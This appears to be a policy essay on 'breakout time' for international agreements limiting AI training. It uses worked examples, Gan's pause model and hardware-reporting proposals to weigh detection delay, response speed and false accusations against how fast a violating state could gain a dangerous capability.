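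Better defences could still make an old model less dangerous. Sastry and colleagues expect that risky capabilities will eventually run on hardware too ordinary to regulate. They suggest using the more powerful, regulated chips to prepare defences before that happens. This seems most promising against hacking, because a stolen model that can exploit certain software flaws becomes less useful as companies fix them, whereas preparing for a new pathogen would take more than software updates.

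For a state that did the forbidden training itself, copying may make little difference to the time left, because it can start using the original on the chips it already has. Copying matters more to what other countries can do afterward, because one hidden backup can undo a successful raid or a negotiated deletion. It also makes sharing easier, because a state that gives an ally a model keeps its own copy and loses only its monopoly, while a state that gives away enough uranium for a bomb has one bomb fewer itself.

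## Setting a breakout time for an AI agreement

An agreement to limit AI training can stop a violator only if the other countries find out and act before the violator has a dangerous capability it can use. As with the JCPOA's one-year target, the test compares two lengths of time:

detection delay + response time < time to a usable dangerous capability

Both sides start counting when the violation starts. The right-hand side covers the training run and whatever work still has to follow it.

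### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A country secretly starts a forbidden training run that takes 90 days, followed by 14 days of post-training and testing, so it has a usable capability on day 104. A foreign intelligence agency discovers the run on day 45, when it is half finished. Governments take 30 days to judge the evidence and another 30 to shut the project down. Their response takes effect on day 105, one day after the capability becomes usable.

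| Case | Discovery | Days to judge | Days to act | Response takes effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | Day 45 | 30 | 30 | Day 105 | 1 day late |
| Governments judge the evidence twice as fast | Day 45 | 15 | 30 | Day 90 | 14 days to spare |
| As above, but a checkpoint is already usable on day 75 | Day 45 | 15 | 30 | Day 90 | 15 days late |
| Discovery comes the day after the run ends | Day 91 | 15 | 30 | Day 136 | 32 days late |
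| As above, but governments accept the evidence at once | Day 91 | 0 | 30 | Day 121 | 17 days late |

Discovery after the run cannot succeed in this example, because only 14 days are left and acting takes 30.

Governments also can't safely rely on the 14 days to spare in the second case. The response takes effect on the day the run ends. If it came five days later, someone might already have copied the weights to a hidden server, and the violator could finish the remaining work elsewhere even after governments seized the data centre. To keep the weights contained, governments have to act by day 90, or earlier if the violator is copying checkpoints.

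In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on arms control and AI, Daley (2026) argues that discovering a forbidden training run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". This is right if the aim is to stop the violator from getting the model. Late discovery could still help against uses that need a very large number of copies running at once, since other countries could target the chips running them.

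The example also treats the day of discovery as fixed, but in practice it depends on luck, so an agreement designed around the average detection delay would fail quite often. With a 60-day response, governments have to discover the run before day 44. If monitoring takes 45 days on average to discover a run, with the same chance of discovering it each day, it would meet that deadline about 62% of the time. If governments judged the evidence in 15 days instead of 30, this would rise to about 73%. To succeed 90% of the time, monitoring would have to average 19 days with the slower response, or 26 with the faster one.

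### Acting on weaker evidence

Critics of the JCPOA expected American agencies to need months just to validate evidence of an Iranian violation. In the example, the whole project takes about three and a half months. A short breakout time therefore pushes governments to act earlier, when the evidence is weaker.

Early evidence will often have an innocent explanation. A data centre may use more power than its declared work requires because its cooling system is faulty. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a "missing chips problem", in which a government secretly diverts some chips and says it has lost them, but some governments that report missing chips really will have lost them.

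Suppose inspectors look into 1,000 suspicious findings, of which 50 are real violations (again, the numbers are invented). In a 30-day inquiry, they identify 45 of the 50 and wrongly blame about 10 of the 950 innocent cases, so fewer than one accusation in five is false. In a 15-day inquiry, they identify the same 45 but wrongly blame 95, so about two accusations in three are false. Halving the time for judgement turned failure into success in the earlier example, but it could also lead to many more false accusations.

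No one seems to have published an estimate of the harm a false accusation under an AI agreement would do. The accused country might lose the use of its data centres for a while, or have to show inspectors commercial and military secrets. It might also decide that complying doesn't protect it, and leave the agreement. The accusers would find it harder to persuade anyone the next time. An air strike in response to a false accusation could start a war.

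How sure a government should be before responding depends on the benefit B of responding to a real violation and the loss L from responding to a false alarm. Responding is worthwhile when the probability of a real violation is above L / (L + B). If the benefit is nine times the loss, any probability above 10% is enough.

The illustrative payoffs in Gan's model of an AI pause give a much higher figure. A country gets 2.5 if both countries keep to the pause, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it keeps to the pause while the other races. Abandoning the pause after a true alarm therefore gains a country 0.4. Abandoning it after a false alarm loses 1.5, assuming the wrongly accused country then starts racing too. On these numbers, a government should be about 79% sure that an alarm is true before it restarts its own programme. Gan does not make this calculation because his model has no false alarms.

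A milder response requires less certainty. If a response worked equally well but the harm from using it by mistake was only 0.1, 20% certainty would be enough. Daley recommends a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious activity, along with graduated consequences, such as closer inspection or suspending access to each other's markets.

A temporary freeze seems especially useful. If the accused country pauses a suspected 90-day run on day 45 while inspectors investigate for 30 days, the run still has 45 days left when the inquiry ends, so governments can judge the evidence without losing time to act. An innocent country loses a month of computing at one site, which it could be compensated for. The main weakness is that the accused country has to cooperate, but a refusal would be evidence against it.

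Better monitoring can also reduce the problem, but only up to a point. Daley describes a cycle in which governments restrict inspectors' access for fear of exposing their secrets. The restrictions leave more doubt about compliance, which opponents of the agreement use to demand even more intrusive inspections. In the test-ban talks of early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, not seismological ones. The countries never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

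An AI agreement would have to settle similar questions, such as how large a hidden training run monitors must be able to detect, how quickly, and with what probability. Governments would do much better to settle these questions in advance, along with which kinds of evidence lead to which consequences, because if they started the argument on day 45, they could easily spend the remaining 59 days on it.

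### Chips that report on their own use

Aarne and Petrie propose shortening the detection delay with extra hardware on each AI chip. A separate security processor, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, would check what the chip is doing and produce reports that other countries can verify. In the worked example, if these reports exposed the run on its first day, a 60-day response would take effect on day 61, with 43 days to spare.

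They compare two kinds of agreement based on this hardware. In one, the chips only report, and governments respond to violations themselves. In the other, the chips also block forbidden training, and changing the rules requires digital signatures from all or most member countries.

Aarne and Petrie think chips that only report violations would probably be more stable than chips that enforce the rules. Enforcement would prevent a country from simply deciding to ignore the rules. But if one country secretly found a way around the restrictions, the others' chips would still be locked, and the violator could refuse to sign any change that unlocked them. With chips that only report, the other countries could respond as soon as they saw the violation. A violator would need to do something decisive within perhaps a few hours to defeat near-instant reporting, which Aarne and Petrie did not consider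 plausible in April 2025.

Their simple model of a race between two countries shows why a fast response to cheating matters. It suggests that a 10% risk of catastrophe could be enough to keep both countries in an agreement if each values winning about 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power, and cheating first gives it at most a 75% chance of winning. If losing is worth nothing, cheating is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, slightly more than the 1 from staying in the agreement, so a catastrophe has to be somewhat worse than defeat for the agreement to hold. If a faster response cut the cheater's chance of winning to 60%, cheating would be worth only 0.81, even before counting the harm from a catastrophe.

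The hardware could also help with missing chips. A chip could require a regularly renewed digital licence to keep working, and governments could stop renewing licences for chips that disappeared. A country that had really lost some chips could then prove it wasn't using them.

None of this helps with chips that lack the hardware, including those a country made secretly or hid before the agreement. A violator could also tamper with the hardware. They would need to compromise many chips to train a large model, but compromising one might be enough to smuggle out an existing model. The hardware is still years from being ready, so for now the detection delay depends mostly on inspectors and intelligence agencies.

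### Separate clocks for building, training and use

People who discuss AI breakout time do not always mean the same period. A violator may have to build up its computing capacity, train the model, and prepare the finished weights for use, and each of these has its own clock:

| Clock | Starts when the violator | Stops when the violator | Rough length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Starts obtaining chips or building a data centre | Can begin the training run | 4 to 12 months to build a very large data centre if it already has the chips |
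| Training | Begins the run | Has finished weights | Hours to years, depending on the run and the number of chips |
| Use | Has finished weights | Has a usable dangerous capability | Perhaps one to three weeks for a well-prepared developer with a fairly small model, or no time at all if a checkpoint was good enough |

A single official breakout time would hide large differences between starting points. In the worked example, a country with a suitable data centre needs 104 days to complete the project. A country without one needs about 225 days if building it takes four months, and someone who steals the finished weights needs at most 14.

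The building times in the table come from *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a paper on how countries might relax or leave an AI agreement. Using data from Epoch AI, Finke reports that the fastest planned build of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months, and that the fastest completed build of a leading AI facility took about four months.

Finke uses the shorter figure to choose a notice period for withdrawal. He imagines a country outside the agreement that was far behind but has acquired enough chips for a training run at the agreement's limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. Members need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead of it, so he recommends a notice period of four months. This is fairly short, at the 28th percentile in a sample of 86 international agreements.

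He assumes that members cannot reliably predict or prevent the outsider's build-up. If members were tracking chip sales, they would probably know about it before construction began and could accept a longer notice period. He also assumes that the limit is high enough to require a huge data centre. At the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the chips would fit in an ordinary server room, which might take much less than four months to prepare.

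The notice period also means that a country that withdraws openly and only then starts a 104-day project gives the remaining members more than seven months' warning. The country can prepare data and software during the notice period, but it is still less dangerous than one that stays in the agreement and cheats.

The training clock depends heavily on the number of chips. At the speed that the MIRI draft assumes for an H100, and if large groups of chips work as efficiently as small ones, which is optimistic, the times are:

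| H100 chips | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP | How easily governments could find them, according to the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 117 days | 320 years | May be quite difficult below this number |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3.2 years | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 117 days | Easy |

A small, well-hidden group of chips would take months to exceed a strict training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. A large data centre is easy to find but could exceed it in about a day, before governments could respond. Inspectors would need to be on site already, or have equipment there that could stop the run automatically. But a model just over the limit may not be dangerous, so breaking the limit can take much less time than developing a dangerous capability.

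The draft acknowledges that the existing stock of chips could make breakout too quick. If countries dismantled their AI chips and the industry that makes them, rebuilding the infrastructure might take a decade or more. To preserve the safe use of existing models, the draft would instead gather chips into monitored facilities, where other countries could watch them and disable them if necessary.

The use clock is the hardest to lengthen, which is partly why the MIRI draft calls for a halt before anyone trains a dangerous model. Once such a model exists, an agreement has to control the chips that could run it as well as those that could train another, which requires much more intrusive monitoring.

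### How a pause can shorten its own breakout time

The JCPOA fixed the number of centrifuges Iran could use for enrichment, so breakout time would stay roughly constant while Iran complied. Gan studies what would happen if two countries paused AI development but kept adding chips for other purposes. The follower is six months behind the leader, close to the seven-month gap between the United States and China that Finke assumes. If the follower secretly resumes development while the leader stays paused, its catch-up time is:

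| Months since the pause began | Catch-up time (months) | Average time to discovery needed to deter cheating (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 31 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 27 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 22 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 19 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 15 |

Both countries have complied up to that point, so the gap between their models is the same, but the number of chips the follower could use to close it has changed.

The follower makes progress through its own research and through "diffusion", meaning what it learns from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer. This is why a follower only six months behind needs a year to catch a leader that has stopped. With research at a constant speed, the catch-up time is

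T = ln(1 + u) / d

where d is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the follower's initial progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research. A six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time imply that u is about 3.9 and d about 0.13.

Gan assumes that each country's computing power doubles every six months. Because of diminishing returns, research speed doubles only once a year. A follower that starts cheating after one year therefore does its own research twice as fast, which halves u and cuts T to just over eight months. If it starts after two years, u is a quarter of its original value and T is just over five months. The figures in the table differ slightly because the full model also lets research speed up during the catch-up period.

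A fixed time limit for detecting violations would therefore become inadequate. At the start of the pause, detecting a violation after ten months is soon enough if the response is quick. If a violation began a year later and also took ten months to detect, the follower would have overtaken the leader by the time it was found.

The next step in the model is to find how long both countries would be willing to pay for enough monitoring. A successful secret breakout is worth 3.2 to the cheater, complying is worth 2.5, and being caught in time, after which the race resumes, is worth 1.0. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of getting caught in time reaches 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32%.

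Neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. At the assumed price, that buys one discovery every 18 months on average. Monitoring at that rate takes 6.89 months to reach a 32% chance of discovery, a period called the "critical window". The follower's catch-up time falls below this window 18.9 months into the pause. After that, more monitoring could still deter cheating, but the countries would rather race than pay for it.

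Any delay in responding makes this date earlier. The agreement lasts only until month 14.8 if the leader needs one month to restart development after discovering a violation, and until month 10.9 if it needs two. By comparison, Plan A, the AI Futures Project proposal that Gan uses as his main example, calls for a five-year pause from 2035 to 2040.

These dates are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan says no evidence guides some of the values he assigns to survival and strategic control. Halving the price of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months even at the beginning, which is too short for any agreement at the standard price of monitoring.

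The model's standard for success is also low. A 32% chance of discovery is enough to make cheating unattractive on average, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed about 68% of the time. Even if both countries spent the most they were willing to, a breakout at the start of the pause would succeed about half the time. Governments worried about a catastrophe would presumably want the odds of a successful breakout to be much lower.

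However, overtaking a paused leader may not be decisive. In Gan's scenario, even if the follower cheats from the start and the leader waits the full 36 months before restarting, the leader still reaches the most advanced level first, in month 39.6. The critical window matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country could use it for a devastating cyberattack.

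Probably the most useful result is that a pause becomes easier to break if it freezes models but lets computing power grow. This holds regardless of the exact payoffs. If computing power doubles every three months instead of six, the agreement lasts until month 10.9 instead of 18.9. To address this, the MIRI draft would let its governing council cap annual AI chip production. Countries could then replace old chips and expand modestly, but not stockpile enough for a rapid breakout.

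### AI that speeds up AI research

In Gan's model, a follower needs months to catch up, partly because research takes time. Barnett and Scher warn that if AI systems can automate AI research, breakout times "may be very short, even given limited compute". They think countries might then have to delete those systems and go back to weaker ones, although it looks difficult to confirm the deletion.

The MIRI draft uses an estimate that, as training methods improve, the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a permitted run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match what a run of 10²⁵ FLOP achieves today after about 2.1 years. If AI systems made research ten times as fast, this would take about two and a half months. The violator would never have to exceed the limit on training, so monitoring designed to find large runs would not detect the violation.

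The tenfold figure is arbitrary, and research may not speed up that much. Researchers have to test their ideas with experiments that need chips. In Gan's model, quadrupling the chips used for research only doubles its speed, and a shortage of chips would slow automated researchers too. Barnett and Scher list how far algorithmic progress depends on computing power as an open research question. Discoveries also come unevenly. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven on its own, according to an estimate in the MIRI draft. Another such discovery could shorten breakout time with little warning.

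The draft therefore bans some AI research as well as large training runs. According to the draft, probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, so governments could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. These checks would be much less reliable if AI systems could do the research, because there would be no employees who might report it.

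### Keeping permitted models two to three years from danger

One proposal from September 2026 uses breakout time to decide which models to allow. It would ban even some models that are not yet dangerous, setting the limit low enough that a skilled, well-funded team starting from permitted models would need at least two to three years to reach dangerous capabilities, including fully automated AI research and the ability to help carry out a biological attack.

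The distance is there because progress may accelerate near the end. If better models speed up research, getting from 80% to 100% of the way to a dangerous capability could take less time than getting from 60% to 80%. A model at 80% might be harmless in itself and still leave other countries too little time to respond.

The target of two to three years is meant to include a large margin for error, so that governments actually have at least one year to react. If breakout took only a third of the estimated time, a three-year target would still leave them a year, but a one-year target would leave four months. This caution seems reasonable because estimates of Iran's breakout time varied widely even with a well-understood formula, and there is no such formula for AI progress.

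Meeting the target is much harder than justifying it. The author thought fully automated AI research was only one to two years away at the current pace. The agreement would therefore have to move the starting point backward, partly by destroying the weights of the most capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.

Deleting models would add only about four months to the breakout time, because anyone can start from the best open-weight models, which are about four months behind the best closed ones. If it would take 12 to 24 months to get from the best closed models to dangerous ones, deleting every model more capable than the open ones would increase this to about 16 to 28 months. Most of that range is below the target, even if every government honestly deleted its copies, which inspectors could not confirm.

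The rest would have to come from limiting chips, which the proposal also suggests. To stretch 16 months to 32, an agreement would have to halve the speed of research. On Gan's assumption about diminishing returns, that means cutting the computing power available for research to a quarter. An agreement could do this by dismantling chips or by monitoring what people use them for, but a country that decided to break out would still have the monitored chips.

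The proposal would also adjust the limit over time. If someone published a method that made training much more efficient, for example, the authority overseeing the pause might ban the strongest permitted model and order its destruction. Adjusting the limit is sensible because a fixed one could become too loose, but companies and governments could come to depend on a model and then have to delete it at short notice. The longer they had used it, the more reason they would have to keep a secret copy.
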